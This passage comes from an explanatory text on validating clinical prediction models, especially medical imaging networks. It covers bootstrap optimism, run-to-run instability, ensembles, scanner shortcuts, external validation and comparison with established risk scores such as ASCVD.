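Memorising also makes the index too low, for the same reason that it makes Harrell's correction too small. An example is the useless network that memorises its training patients and gives everyone else a risk of 0 or 1 at random. For a patient in the cohort, about 63% of the refitted networks have trained on that patient and so give the same risk as the original. Half of the remaining 37% give the opposite risk, so the index is about 0.18. For a new patient, half of all refitted networks would give the opposite risk, and the index would be 0.50. Developers can avoid the problem by using only out-of-bag predictions or a separate set of patients.

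### Random starts and training order

A standard logistic regression gives the same model every time it is fitted to the same data, but a neural network usually gives a different one. This is because its training starts from random weights and processes the patients in small batches in random order.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the random start and batch order from the effect of the training sample. They simulated patients with five predictors, two of them noise, and trained each type of model 100 times on either 500 or 5,000 patients. In one version, every run had a new training sample, and in the other, only the random start and batch order changed. They applied all the models to the same 10,000 new patients.

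The study used two measures of how much a patient's predicted risk varies between models. The interval width is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the patient's 100 predicted risks. The decision flip rate is the share of all pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. Of Ines's five refitted models, three put her above the threshold and two below, so 3 × 2 = 6 of the 10 pairs disagree and her flip rate is 0.6. With 100 models, the highest possible rate is just over 0.5.

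The models had nearly equal overall accuracy, at 72% to 74% with 500 patients and 74% with 5,000, but their interval widths were very different. The table gives the average widths for patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5.

| Model | Weights | 500 patients: new sample | 500 patients: same sample | 5,000 patients: new sample | 5,000 patients: same sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
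| Network with one hidden layer | 281 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Network with two hidden layers | 33,841 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.09 |

In Miller and Blume's neural networks, random starts and training order caused less variation than a new training sample, although they conclude that the two can cause equal variation. In the two-layer network, the interval from random starts and order alone was 28% as wide as the interval from new samples with 500 patients, and 60% as wide with 5,000. The closest match came from a logistic regression trained in random batches like a network, with widths of 0.105 and 0.114 at 5,000 patients.

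With ten times as many patients, the two-layer network's interval from new samples shrank by about two thirds, but the interval from random starting weights and training order shrank by only a third. Even with a large cohort, retraining the network may therefore give a patient a different predicted risk.

### Variation between training runs in medical imaging

The same pattern occurs in networks trained on medical images. Zech, Forde and Littman (2019), in *Individual predictions matter*, retrained CheXNet, a network that looks for 14 findings on chest X-rays, 50 times. They kept the 78,468 training images and the starting weights the same and changed only the order of the images. For each finding, they ranked 22,433 test X-rays by predicted probability. On average, an X-ray's highest and lowest ranks across the 50 runs were 43 percentile points apart. One X-ray was at the 48th percentile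 for pneumonia in one run and at the 95th in another.

The AUC for pneumonia varied by no more than 0.023 across 95% of the runs. The 43-point difference is between the highest and lowest of 50 runs, so two runs chosen at random would usually differ by less.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 1,500 networks on five kinds of image, including CT scans, breast ultrasounds and chest X-rays. For each combination of dataset and network design, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. The share of test images on which the 50 networks did not all agree ranged from 1.2% for one design on blood cell images to 50% for another on breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound dataset had only 546 images for training and 156 for testing.

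Choosing the best of the 50 networks doesn't solve the problem, because networks that did well on the validation images often did worse on the test images. The network that Lockfisch and colleagues had used for tuning was no better than the others. Larger networks made more consistent predictions only where they were also more accurate.

Overall accuracy also varies when developers retrain an algorithm. Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023, *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*) retrained three published cancer algorithms seven to ten times each on the same data. Each algorithm already averaged 5 or 20 networks.

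| Task | Training cases | AUC gap between best and worst run | Standard deviation of AUC, averaged networks | Standard deviation of AUC, single networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 3,050 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT | 242 | 0.038 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 5,282 | 0.017 | 0.005 | 0.012 to 0.024 |

The single networks also trained on different cross-validation folds, so their larger spread is not due to random starts alone.

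These gaps are as large as many of the improvements that imaging papers report. When Bosma and colleagues compared pairs of runs of the same algorithm with a common bootstrap test on the test patients, 15% of the comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, three times the expected 5%. The test accounts for the choice of test patients but not for random variation between training runs. To show that one training method is better than another, developers have to train both several times. Bosma and colleagues suggest five to ten runs, and one run of their prostate or pancreas algorithm took about 180 hours on a graphics processor.

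### Averaging several networks

The simplest remedy is to train several networks, called an ensemble, and average their predictions. Zech and colleagues divided their 50 networks into five groups of ten and averaged the predictions in each group. This reduced the standard deviation of an X-ray's predictions, as a share of their mean, from 0.543 to 0.169. Averaging ten independent predictions would reduce it by a factor of √10, to 0.172, so the differences between runs behaved almost exactly like independent noise.

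An ensemble of ten networks takes ten times as much computing, both in training and for every new scan. All ten also learn from the same patients, so if that sample is unusual, their average prediction will be too. Riley and colleagues note that ensembles reduce instability but don't eliminate it. The random forest in the GUSTO-I table averaged 500 trees, and its instability index was still more than twice that of the LASSO regression.

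To measure how much an ensemble depends on the sample, developers would have to rebuild the whole ensemble on each bootstrap sample. With 200 samples and ten networks per ensemble, that means training 2,000 networks, which would take about two weeks at ten minutes each.

Developers can also use disagreement within the ensemble as a warning. Lockfisch and colleagues let ensembles of two, five or ten networks make a diagnosis only when all members agreed, and left the other images to a doctor. The remaining diagnoses were more often correct, and in most cases two ensembles agreed more often than two single networks did. The exceptions were mainly in the small ultrasound dataset. But some patients get no prediction, and larger ensembles leave out more of them.

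Averaging predictions from bootstrap models can change a decision even when the original model is simple. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) describe a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 5%. The fitted regression predicts a risk of 5.1%, but the bootstrap average is 4.7%. They prefer the average because it accounts for uncertainty in the model's weights.

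### A bootstrap penalty during training

Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-Based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tried to get the stability of an ensemble from a single network. They first train 200 networks on 200 bootstrap samples. They then train the final network on the full cohort with an extra term in its loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × average distance from the bootstrap networks' predictions

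The distance is the absolute difference between the log risks that the final network and a bootstrap network predict for the same patient, averaged over patients and over 100 bootstrap networks drawn at random at each step. Increasing λ, which sets the strength of the penalty, moves the final network's predictions closer to the ensemble's.

Matijevic and Yau tested small networks with two hidden layers on three clinical datasets. They measured how far each model's predictions were from the median prediction of the bootstrap networks.

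| Dataset | Ordinary network | Network with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GUSTO-I (heart attack) | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| SUPPORT (serious illness in hospital) | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The AUCs did not change much. A plain average of the 200 bootstrap networks was closer still to the median, as expected. The penalty's advantage is that the hospital runs one network instead of 200 and can examine how it uses each predictor. In the ensemble, different networks relied on different predictors.

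These results probably overstate the gain in stability, because the penalty pulls the network towards the bootstrap predictions and success is measured by closeness to those same predictions. A more direct test would repeat the whole procedure on a second sample and compare the two final networks. The ordinary network is also an odd baseline. In GUSTO-I, 87% of its predictions differed significantly from the bootstrap median, compared with about 5% expected for a typical network from the same procedure. It may have been unusual, since Matijevic and Yau trained only one ordinary network per dataset, or training on bootstrap samples may have shifted the predictions.

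The method takes 201 rounds of training. At an hour per round, an image network would need more than eight days, compared with ten hours to train ten networks and average them. A team that has already bootstrapped its model could reuse the refitted networks and would need only one more round. Matijevic and Yau have tested the method only on tables of clinical data with yes-or-no outcomes, and leave images and survival times to future work.

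### When an unstable risk changes the treatment

Variation in a patient's predicted risk affects treatment only if it crosses a decision threshold. In Miller and Blume's simulation, the threshold was about 0.53. Pairs of two-layer networks, each trained on a new sample of 500 patients, disagreed 40% of the time about patients with a true risk between 0.4 and 0.5, but only 2% of the time about those between 0.2 and 0.3. In their GUSTO-I data, high-risk patients had the widest intervals, but their risk was far above the 7% treatment threshold, so most of that variation would not have changed anyone's treatment.

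Statisticians disagree about how much the remaining variation in a patient's predicted risk matters. Riley, Collins and their co-authors want every model to give a range for each predicted risk, although they don't think doctors should always show it to patients. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, argue that a model is worth using if it improves decisions across a population, even when another equally useful model would advise some patients differently. Doctors are inconsistent too. Zech and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists disagreed with a colleague's reading of an abdominal CT scan 30% of the time, and with their own earlier reading 25% of the time.

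### Stable and wrong

A model that gives every patient a risk of 28% has an instability index of 0 and a C-index of 0.5. Stability is therefore of little use without accuracy, and heavy penalties can make a model stable just by pushing all its predictions towards the average.

Networks can also all make the same mistake. Lockfisch and colleagues found images that all 50 networks misclassified, and ensembles could not flag them because the networks didn't disagree. This was clearest in the chest X-rays, where ensembles became more consistent but kept making some of the same errors. If the sickest patients in a cohort all had their scans on one machine, every refitted network could learn to recognise that machine and give stable predictions based on it rather than on signs of disease.

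Riley and Collins state that the bootstrap examines instability only in the population the cohort came from. It also repeats the developers' choices in every sample, so it can't show how much the predictions depend on those choices.

Barreñada and colleagues trained models on artificial patients generated from hospital records to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, then applied them to the same 100 real patients. When only the training sample changed, which is the only variation that bootstrapping one cohort would show, the average 95% range of a patient's predicted risk fell from 0.22 with 400 training patients to 0.04 with 10,000. They then varied the type of model, the way of measuring the tumour and the hospital that supplied the data as well, producing 59,400 models for each sample size. With 10,000 training patients, the average range was 0.39, although the average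 AUC was still at least 0.92.

Instability also makes the results of a later test on outside patients less certain. Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley (2026), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models*, split the uncertainty of an external result into a part due to the model's instability and a part due to the limited number of test patients. In their example, instability accounted for 12% of the variance of the Brier score but 78% of the variance of the calibration slope. More test patients would make that Brier score much more precise, but would improve the slope's precision only slightly unless the developers also trained a more stable model.

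## What resampling one hospital's patients cannot show about other hospitals

Bootstrapping and cross-validation use only the patients in the development cohort. If those patients all came from one hospital, these methods estimate how well the model would do on that hospital's next patients, not on patients at other hospitals.

### Two kinds of new patient

A model can generalise in two senses. It is reproducible if it works on new patients from the population the development cohort came from, meaning people the same hospital would have scanned in the same years, on the same machines and under the same referral rules. It is transportable if it also works at a different hospital, on a different scanner, in a later period or on a different mix of patients.

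Bootstrapping assesses only reproducibility. Harrell's correction uses only patients from the development hospital, so it can show that a network learned chance patterns, but not that a real pattern at that hospital is absent at other hospitals.

A hospital's own scans and patients may also change after the development cohort is collected, for example when it buys a new scanner or a new drug changes who survives. Collins and colleagues give the example of surgery, where better techniques have improved survival, so a model built on older records will tend to overestimate risk. 4Dsurvival's patients were scanned between 2004 and 2017, and even a perfectly corrected C-index would describe only patients of that period. Collins and colleagues therefore want a model tested separately in each population where doctors plan to use it, and they argue that nobody can prove a model valid everywhere.

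### A scanner mark that predicts death

Suppose Hospital A has two scanners. The older one is next to intensive care, so it scans the sickest patients, and it leaves a faint bright line at the edge of every image. A network trained on 300 patients learns to detect the line and nothing else.

| Hospital A | Patients | Died within two years | Risk predicted by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line on the scan | 100 | 60 | 60% |
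| No line | 200 | 20 | 10% |

There are 80 × 220 = 17,600 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. The network ranks 10,800 of them correctly and ties on 6,000. Each tie counts as half, so its AUC is 13,800 / 17,600, or 0.78. Its calibration is perfect.

Bootstrapping doesn't lower this figure. Each bootstrap sample contains about 100 patients with the line, give or take 8, and about 60% of them died. Every refitted network learns the line again and scores about 0.78 on both its own sample and the original cohort, so the estimated optimism is close to zero. Out-of-bag scoring, the .632+ estimate and nested cross-validation give similar results, because the patients they hold back were imaged on the same two scanners.

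These methods gave correct results for Hospital A. The line is associated with death there, and the network would score about 0.78 on the hospital's next patients too, as long as the old scanner stays next to intensive care. Suppose two other hospitals, each with 300 patients and 80 deaths, install the network. Hospital B's scanner leaves no line. Hospital C has the same old scanner but uses it for routine check-ups, so 10 of its 100 patients with a line died, compared with 70 of the 200 without one.

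| | Hospital A, corrected by bootstrapping | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Average predicted risk | 27% | 10% | 27% |
| Patients who died | 27% | 27% | 27% |

At Hospital C the network does worse than chance, although its average predicted risk is exactly right.

Researchers call a feature like this line a shortcut, though real shortcuts are usually less obvious. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which networks could predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray, and the networks that relied on such demographic cues performed worse in new settings.

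Developers can sometimes detect a shortcut without outside patients. If Hospital A's team calculated the AUC separately for each scanner, it would get 0.50 for both, because the network gives everyone on the same scanner the same risk. But the team would need to know which machine each patient had used, and the bootstrap results would give it no reason to suspect the scanner.

### Why accuracy changes at another hospital

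A shortcut is only one of five main reasons a model's accuracy can change on outside patients, and several can act at once.

| Cause | What happens | Usual effect on the C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover optimism | the internal estimate was too high to begin with | falls |
| Case mix | the outside patients differ more, or less, from one another in risk | rises or falls |
| Image acquisition | another scanner or protocol changes the pictures | falls |
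| Changed link between image and outcome | the same finding now means a higher or lower risk | rises or falls |
| Chance | the outside cohort is too small for a precise result | rises or falls |

Memorisation and mistakes in splitting the data can both leave optimism in internal results. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* describes a network that screens eye photographs for 15 diseases. Its developers first split the data by image, so photographs of one patient could fall on both sides of the split. When they split by patient, the average AUC dropped from 0.976 to 0.934. In a small clinic test of 68 cases, overall accuracy was only 64.7%. The developers partly attribute this to a change in case mix, since 51% of the clinic cases were normal compared with 21% of the internal test images. They measured the effect of the splitting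 mistake but not of the changed mix, and accuracy can't be compared directly with AUC, so the size of the remaining gap is unclear.

**Case mix.** Ranking patients is easier when their risks are far apart. Model A, the well-calibrated model from the first section, divided 300 patients into three equal groups with risks of 20%, 50% and 80%, and its C-index was 0.77. At a hospital whose three groups have true risks of 40%, 50% and 60%, a model that predicts exactly those risks has a C-index of 0.59. The C-index is lower because these patients' risks are closer together, even though the predictions are just as accurate.

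Suleman and colleagues review a network that detects fractures in neck CT scans. When researchers tested it on older trauma patients, it still found 86% of the fractures, but the share of fracture-free patients it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. The reviewers suggest that age-related bone changes or differences in scan quality were responsible, and both may have contributed. Broader training data can help. In one brain MRI study, a network trained partly on artificial images of multiple sclerosis had an AUC of 0.933 on outside patients, compared with 0.836 when trained without those images.

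4Dsurvival has some protection against scanner marks because its input is measurements of heart motion, not pixels. But if the network that outlines the heart makes more mistakes on another hospital's scans, those mistakes will alter the measurements.

The link between images and outcomes can also change. If a new drug helps mainly patients with a badly weakened right ventricle, the same heart motion would carry a lower risk than it did in the development cohort, even on an identical scanner. Hospitals may also define the outcome differently. For example, one may count a suspected relapse while another waits for a biopsy.

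**Chance.** External cohorts are often small. With a few dozen events, the C-index can easily be 0.05 too high or too low.

### Separating case mix from a faulty model

Statisticians can estimate how much of a change is due to case mix by calculating a benchmark:

1. Apply the unchanged model to the outside patients and record their predicted risks.
2. Calculate the C-index that these patients would give, on average, if every predicted risk were exactly right.
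3. Compare this benchmark with the corrected C-index from the development cohort and with the C-index actually observed outside.

Suppose a model's corrected C-index is 0.77, its benchmark at a second hospital is 0.59 and its observed C-index there is 0.55. The drop from 0.77 to 0.59 reflects the narrower spread of predicted risks at the second hospital. The remaining drop of 0.04 comes from optimism left after correction, differences in the images, a different relationship between predictors and outcome, or chance, and the benchmark can't be used to distinguish these causes.

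The benchmark can mislead when the model reads images, because it relies on the model's own predictions. At Hospital B in the scanner example, the patients differ as much as ever, but the network no longer detects the differences and gives everyone a risk of 10%. If everyone's risk really were 10%, no model could rank the patients, so the benchmark is 0.50. The observed AUC is also 0.50, which makes the whole drop from 0.78 look like case mix. Checking calibration exposes the problem, because 27% of the patients died.

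A second approach uses recorded patient characteristics instead of the model's predictions. Suppose half of the development cohort had severe symptoms but only a quarter of the outside patients do. Researchers can match the mix by giving each severe outside patient a weight of 2 and each mild one a weight of 2/3, and then recalculate the C-index. According to Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, a reweighted C-index close to the internal one means that the model works for the kind of patient it was built on. If it is still much lower, they suspect overfitting or a changed link between predictors and outcome. The method can adjust only for recorded characteristics.

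Reweighting gives less weight to unfamiliar patients, but Azizmalayeri and colleagues also want to know how the model performs on them. They train an autoencoder, the type of network used in 4Dsurvival, on development patients left out of the prediction model's training. A large reconstruction error means a patient is unlike the development cohort, so researchers can report accuracy separately for familiar and unfamiliar patients. They can also send the trained autoencoder to another hospital without sharing patient records.

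The group tried this on Dutch registry data, predicting death after heart valve replacement through a blood vessel and treating one hospital at a time as the external one. In several cases the usual external result looked poor, but accuracy in some groups of patients matched internal validation. In others an acceptable overall figure hid poor accuracy in particular groups. Poor accuracy on unfamiliar patients matters a great deal if doctors will use the model at the hospital that treats them, but less if it will stay at the development hospital. The registry data were tables of clinical data, so an image model would also need a measure of similarity between scans.

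### Internal and external results side by side

Reviewers have compared internal and external results for many imaging networks, though most of these networks detect disease rather than predict its course. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviews networks that identify standard views of a fetus, and includes 27 studies that tested a network at a centre that supplied no training data. Accuracy dropped by a median of 0.064 in these studies, and by 0.118 or more in a quarter of them. Suleman and colleagues found only six CT or MRI models with both internal and external results, and the median drop in AUC was about 0.03.

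Older reviews support this. *Radiology artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that performance fell by an average of 6% across 77 studies, with changes ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) found that performance fell by at least 0.05 in 49% of 86 algorithms and by at least 0.10 in 24%. No feature of the studies explained which algorithms would lose performance.

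Two 2026 reviews of predictive models seem more encouraging. In both, the pooled AUC was 0.86 in internal validation and 0.84 in external validation. The reviews are Jin, Yuan and Chen's *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Based Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Prostate Cancer Biochemical Recurrence* and Li, Gao and colleagues' *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer*, which covers models that predict whether treatment before surgery will eliminate a tumour.

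These averages mostly compare different models, so they don't show that a typical model loses only 0.02. Only four of the 28 prostate studies and ten of the 33 oesophageal studies supplied both internal and external results. Based on the oesophageal review, a model in a similar new study would probably identify between 57% and 89% of complete responders in internal validation, but between 34% and 93% in external validation. The external range is wider partly because it is based on fewer datasets, 16 compared with 27.

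Publication bias probably makes all of these figures look better than they should. Collins and colleagues suspect that researchers mostly publish favourable external results, and that developers are less likely to report that their own model failed.

Developers can't tell from good internal results which of several networks will hold up elsewhere. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* (2026) compares three ready-made encoders for grading diabetic eye disease. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of each encoder, using one collection of eye photographs, then tested it unchanged on another.

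| Encoder | AUC in the development collection | AUC in the outside collection |
|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.985 | 0.915 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.981 | 0.745 |
| RETFound | 0.983 | 0.697 |

The development figures differ by 0.004. They came from cross-validation, so each photograph was new to the classifier that graded it. The outside figures differ by more than 0.2, and no resampling of the first collection could have predicted that gap.

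External results can also be better than internal ones. AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?* reports that about 5% of the algorithms reviewed by Yu and colleagues improved by at least 0.05. Pearson's *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises* describes one case in which the reviewers thought a public set of breast ultrasound images contained only very straightforward examples. Yu and colleagues link such gains to unrepresentative data or leaks between the datasets, and a summary of their review for the Radiological Society of North America advises caution about them.

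Very little of this evidence concerns bootstrapped prognostic models. Of the 48 studies in *AI in Cancer Prognosis*, 44 used cross-validation and one used bootstrapping. Five tested a model externally. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of eye cancer models, describes a model with a bootstrap-corrected AUC of 0.849 and an AUC of 0.861 on 240 outside patients. Its calibration was worse in the outside patients, probably because the population differed.

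### Two regression models that moved in opposite directions

Two regression models show how the five causes can combine. Both could overfit only slightly, and their developers corrected them with 1,000 bootstrap samples.

*Developing a prediction model for disease‐free survival* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2019) used records of 1,561 Korean patients who had surgery for cancer of the upper urinary tract. Its model estimates the chance of living three years without a relapse from seven predictors, such as age and tumour stage. The apparent C-index was 0.785 and the corrected C-index was 0.774, but in 128 patients from the National Cancer Center the C-index was 0.657 (confidence interval 0.560 to 0.755).

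Chance could account for part of this fall of 0.117, but probably not all of it. The fall is a little more than twice its standard error, so a drop this large would be unusual if the true C-index were the same in both groups. A narrower spread of risk among the outside patients is also unlikely to explain it. Advanced tumours, which triple the hazard in the model, made up 41% of the development cohort and 49% of the outside patients, and a nearly even split spreads risk at least as widely.

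A changed link is more plausible, and could arise with one of the model's predictors, doctors' ratings of fitness for surgery. The model gives a lower risk to patients rated as less fit, the opposite of what doctors would expect. Kim and colleagues think this is because surgeons operated on frail patients only when the tumour was small. If so, frailty is a sign of a small tumour at these hospitals, much as the bright line was a sign of severe illness at Hospital A. The model's predictions would be misleading at a hospital that also operates on frail patients with large tumours.

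The paper is unclear about how separate the two cohorts were. Its text lists the National Cancer Center among the five hospitals that supplied the 1,561 patients, but its table of characteristics says they came from four. Any overlap would have made the external result look better than it should.

The second model scored higher at an outside hospital than at the one where it was built. In *Preoperative MRI features and clinical factors for predicting early recurrence*, Miao, Yang and colleagues (2026) predict whether liver cancer will return within two years of surgery, using a blood marker called PIVKA-II and five features that radiologists judge on MRI scans. They built the model on 258 patients at one hospital in Sichuan and tested it on 62 at another, 30 of whom had a recurrence. The AUC at two years rose from a corrected 0.829 to 0.978, and the C-index from 0.749 to 0.892.

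The calibration slope was 2.7, far above the ideal of 1. A slope above 1 means that the model overestimates low risks and underestimates high ones.

| Group by predicted risk | Patients | Average predicted risk | Recurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16 | 22.0% | 0 |
| Second | 15 | 37.5% | 2 |
| Third | 15 | 75.3% | 12 |
| Highest | 16 | 94.5% | 16 |

These four groups give a rough benchmark. If their average predicted risks were right, the AUC between groups would be about 0.83. The actual recurrences give 0.96, which is slightly below 0.978 because the grouping is coarse. A wider spread of predicted risk therefore explains little of the improvement. The outcomes followed the predictions more closely than the model implied they would, either because the link between predictions and outcomes was stronger at the second hospital or by chance. With only 62 patients, the slope estimate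 is very imprecise (confidence interval 1.9 to 46).

The improvement did not come from the MRI features. The AUC of a model with only clinical and laboratory predictors rose from an apparent 0.769 to 0.973 in the external test, while that of the MRI-only model fell from 0.797 to 0.764. Both hospitals used the same type of scanner with identical settings, so the test provides almost no evidence of how the MRI features would perform on other equipment.

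Follow-up may have distorted the result as well. At the second hospital, 17 of 79 eligible patients were excluded because follow-up information was missing, compared with 14 of 272 at the first. Every patient without a recurrence in the final data had at least 24 months of follow-up, although recruitment ran until December 2025 and follow-up ended in April 2026. Patients who had surgery less than two years before follow-up ended could therefore appear only if their cancer had returned.

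### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Developers whose cohort comes from several hospitals can examine transportability before anyone collects new data. The method, internal-external cross-validation, works like ordinary cross-validation, except that each fold is a whole hospital:

1. Set aside all the patients from one hospital.
2. Repeat the whole model-building procedure, tuning included, on the patients from the other hospitals.
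3. Measure the C-index and calibration of the resulting model at the hospital left out.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until every hospital has been left out once.
5. Compare the results across hospitals, then build the final model on all the patients.

Collins and colleagues give the example of the ISARIC 4C model, which estimates the risk that an adult in hospital with COVID-19 will deteriorate. The cohort had 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK, and the C-index ranged only from 0.75 to 0.77 across the eight regions whose results they show. This is good evidence that the model transfers between UK regions, but hospitals in other countries may differ far more.

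The spread of the results matters as much as the average. If five hospitals give C-indexes of 0.80, 0.79, 0.78, 0.77 and 0.56, the average of 0.74 doesn't show that the model fails at one of them. With the separate results, developers can see the failure and look for the reason, such as a different scanner or a different definition of the outcome.

The method also works for image networks and needs much less computation than the bootstrap, since five hospitals need only five rounds of tuning and training. *Deep learning-based cross-attention fusion of multimodal MRI for survival prediction* (2026) tests a survival network for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, by leaving out one cohort at a time. It sets the boundary between high and low risk at the median score of the training cohorts and applies that boundary unchanged to the cohort left out. Using the left-out cohort's own median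 would have classed half of its patients as high-risk by definition and hidden any general shift in the scores on unfamiliar scans.

Leaving out one hospital at a time works in a multicentre cohort only if each hospital has enough events and the remaining hospitals have enough data to train a model. Two hospitals give only two results, each from a network trained on a single hospital's patients. If 600 patients were spread evenly over five hospitals, with the same death rate as in the 4Dsurvival cohort, each hospital would have about 34 deaths. The confidence interval for each C-index would then be roughly 0.2 wide, as it was for Kim and colleagues' outside patients, so only large differences between hospitals would be detectable. A single-centre cohort like 4Dsurvival's can't be divided by hospital. Its developers could leave out one period or one scanner at a time, if the records allow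 it, but with 85 deaths in total, each group would have few.

The results can also be confusing when a shortcut exists at only one hospital. Suppose Hospital A, with its bright line, is one of five. When developers leave out Hospital A, the network trains without seeing the line and may do well. The shortcut hurts performance when they leave out one of the others, because the network then learns from Hospital A's images to rely on a mark that the test patients don't have. If all five hospitals send their sickest patients to the same type of old scanner, the network will pass every round, and only testing at a hospital with different equipment or habits will reveal the problem.

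## Comparing an image model with an established risk score

An image model can work equally well at every hospital and still be of little use if doctors already have a formula that ranks the same patients just as well. A C-index of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without the C-index of an existing formula on the same patients. A formula that uses only age might also reach 0.75 in a cohort aged 30 to 90, but it would do little better than chance in a cohort where everyone is about 60.

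The most useful comparison is with the score doctors use now, because they have to decide whether to replace it or add to it. In the United States, doctors use the ASCVD score to help decide whether a healthy person should take a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The score uses nine inputs, such as age, blood pressure and smoking, to estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack or stroke, and doctors consider a statin when the risk is 7.5% or higher. No one has compared 4Dsurvival with a score in clinical use. Its lead of 0.11 was over models that Bello and colleagues had fitted themselves.

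Established scores for the same disease often rank patients about equally well. *Comparisons of established risk prediction models for cardiovascular disease* (Siontis, Tzoulaki and colleagues, 2012) reviews 56 head-to-head comparisons of eight scores. The AUCs differed by more than 5% (for example, 0.70 against 0.74) in only ten of them.

### Three kinds of comparison

Developers can compare an image model with a baseline refitted on their own cohort, with a published score applied unchanged, or with a combination of the score and the image model.

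To build a refitted baseline, developers fit a new regression to the development cohort using measurements that doctors already have. The baseline and the network then learn from the same patients, so both have optimism, which developers can estimate with the same bootstrap samples. Because Harrell's correction can miss part of a network's optimism, out-of-bag scoring gives a fairer comparison. The result shows whether the image holds information that the measurements lack, but not whether the network beats the established score, which has different weights from the refitted baseline.

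A published risk score's C-index needs no correction for optimism in the cohort used to develop the image model, provided that the score's developers did not use those patients. The image model's C-index does need correction, because the model was fitted to those patients. After correcting it, the image model's developers can say which of the two would do better on the same hospital's next patients.

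To test the combination of an established risk score and an image network, developers compare a regression that includes both with the score alone. If they use the network's predictions for its own training patients, the regression will give those predictions too much weight. If the network had memorised every outcome, its predictions would be perfect and the regression would give the clinical score no weight. Developers can avoid this by using out-of-bag predictions as the input, or by training the network on other patients. If they bootstrap the combination, they have to retrain the network in every sample, a step that Fu and colleagues skipped when they combined their gene score with age and tumour stage.

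| Rival | Question | What bootstrapping can support |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline refitted on the cohort | Does the image add information to these measurements? | a comparison of both models on the hospital's next patients, preferably with out-of-bag scoring |
| Published score, unchanged | Would this hospital do better with the image model than with the score? | a corrected figure for the image model, while the score needs none |
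| Score plus image model | Should doctors use both? | the gain from the image, if developers retrain the network in every sample |

All three answers apply only to the population that supplied the cohort.

### Comparing ranking, calibration and decisions

Researchers have to compare the image model and the risk score on the same patients, since a different mix of patients changes the C-index of any model. The difference in C-index also needs its own confidence interval. To calculate one for two finished models on a test set, researchers draw a bootstrap sample of patients, calculate both C-indexes on it, record the difference and repeat.

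Suppose a network has C-indexes of 0.74, 0.79 and 0.70 in three bootstrap samples, and a clinical score has 0.70, 0.76 and 0.65 in the same samples. Each model's C-index varies by about 0.1, but the difference between them is always between 0.03 and 0.05. A sample with many hard-to-rank patients lowers both C-indexes, so the difference varies less than either one. Two models can therefore have overlapping confidence intervals even if one is clearly better.

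Researchers should also compare calibration on the same patients, because a model that ranks better can still give worse probabilities.

Net benefit measures the quality of the decisions that follow. It counts the treated patients who would have had the event and subtracts a penalty for those treated unnecessarily:

net benefit = (treated patients with the event / all patients) − (treated patients without the event / all patients) × t / (1 − t)

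Here t is the treatment threshold. A doctor who treats everyone with a risk of at least 10% accepts nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who would have had the event, because the odds at 10% are 1 to 9. Each unnecessary treatment therefore counts as one ninth of a useful one.

The invented Models A and B from the first section ranked 300 patients identically, but Model B predicted a risk of 6% for a group in which 20% died. Doctors who used Model B to treat only patients with a predicted risk above 10% would leave that group untreated.

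| At a threshold of 10% | Treated | Treated who would have died | Treated unnecessarily | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150/300 − 150/300 × 1/9 = 0.444 |
| Model B | 200 | 130 | 70 | 130/300 − 70/300 × 1/9 = 0.407 |
| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For every 1,000 patients, the difference of 0.037 in net benefit is equivalent to finding 37 more who would have died, without any additional unnecessary treatment. But model A does no better than treating everyone, because every group's risk is above the 10% threshold. Researchers should always compare models with treating everyone and treating nobody, since a model that can't beat both is useless at that threshold. They can correct net benefit for optimism with the same bootstrap procedure they use for the C-index.

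### The new model's advantage in its own cohort

An optimism-corrected C-index estimates how well the new model performs at the hospital where it was developed. The published score was developed elsewhere, perhaps on patients treated 20 years earlier, so its C-index at this hospital already reflects any loss from moving to a new site. A 0.03 lead over the score could therefore disappear when the new model is tested at another hospital, since Suleman and colleagues found a median drop of about 0.03 at outside sites.

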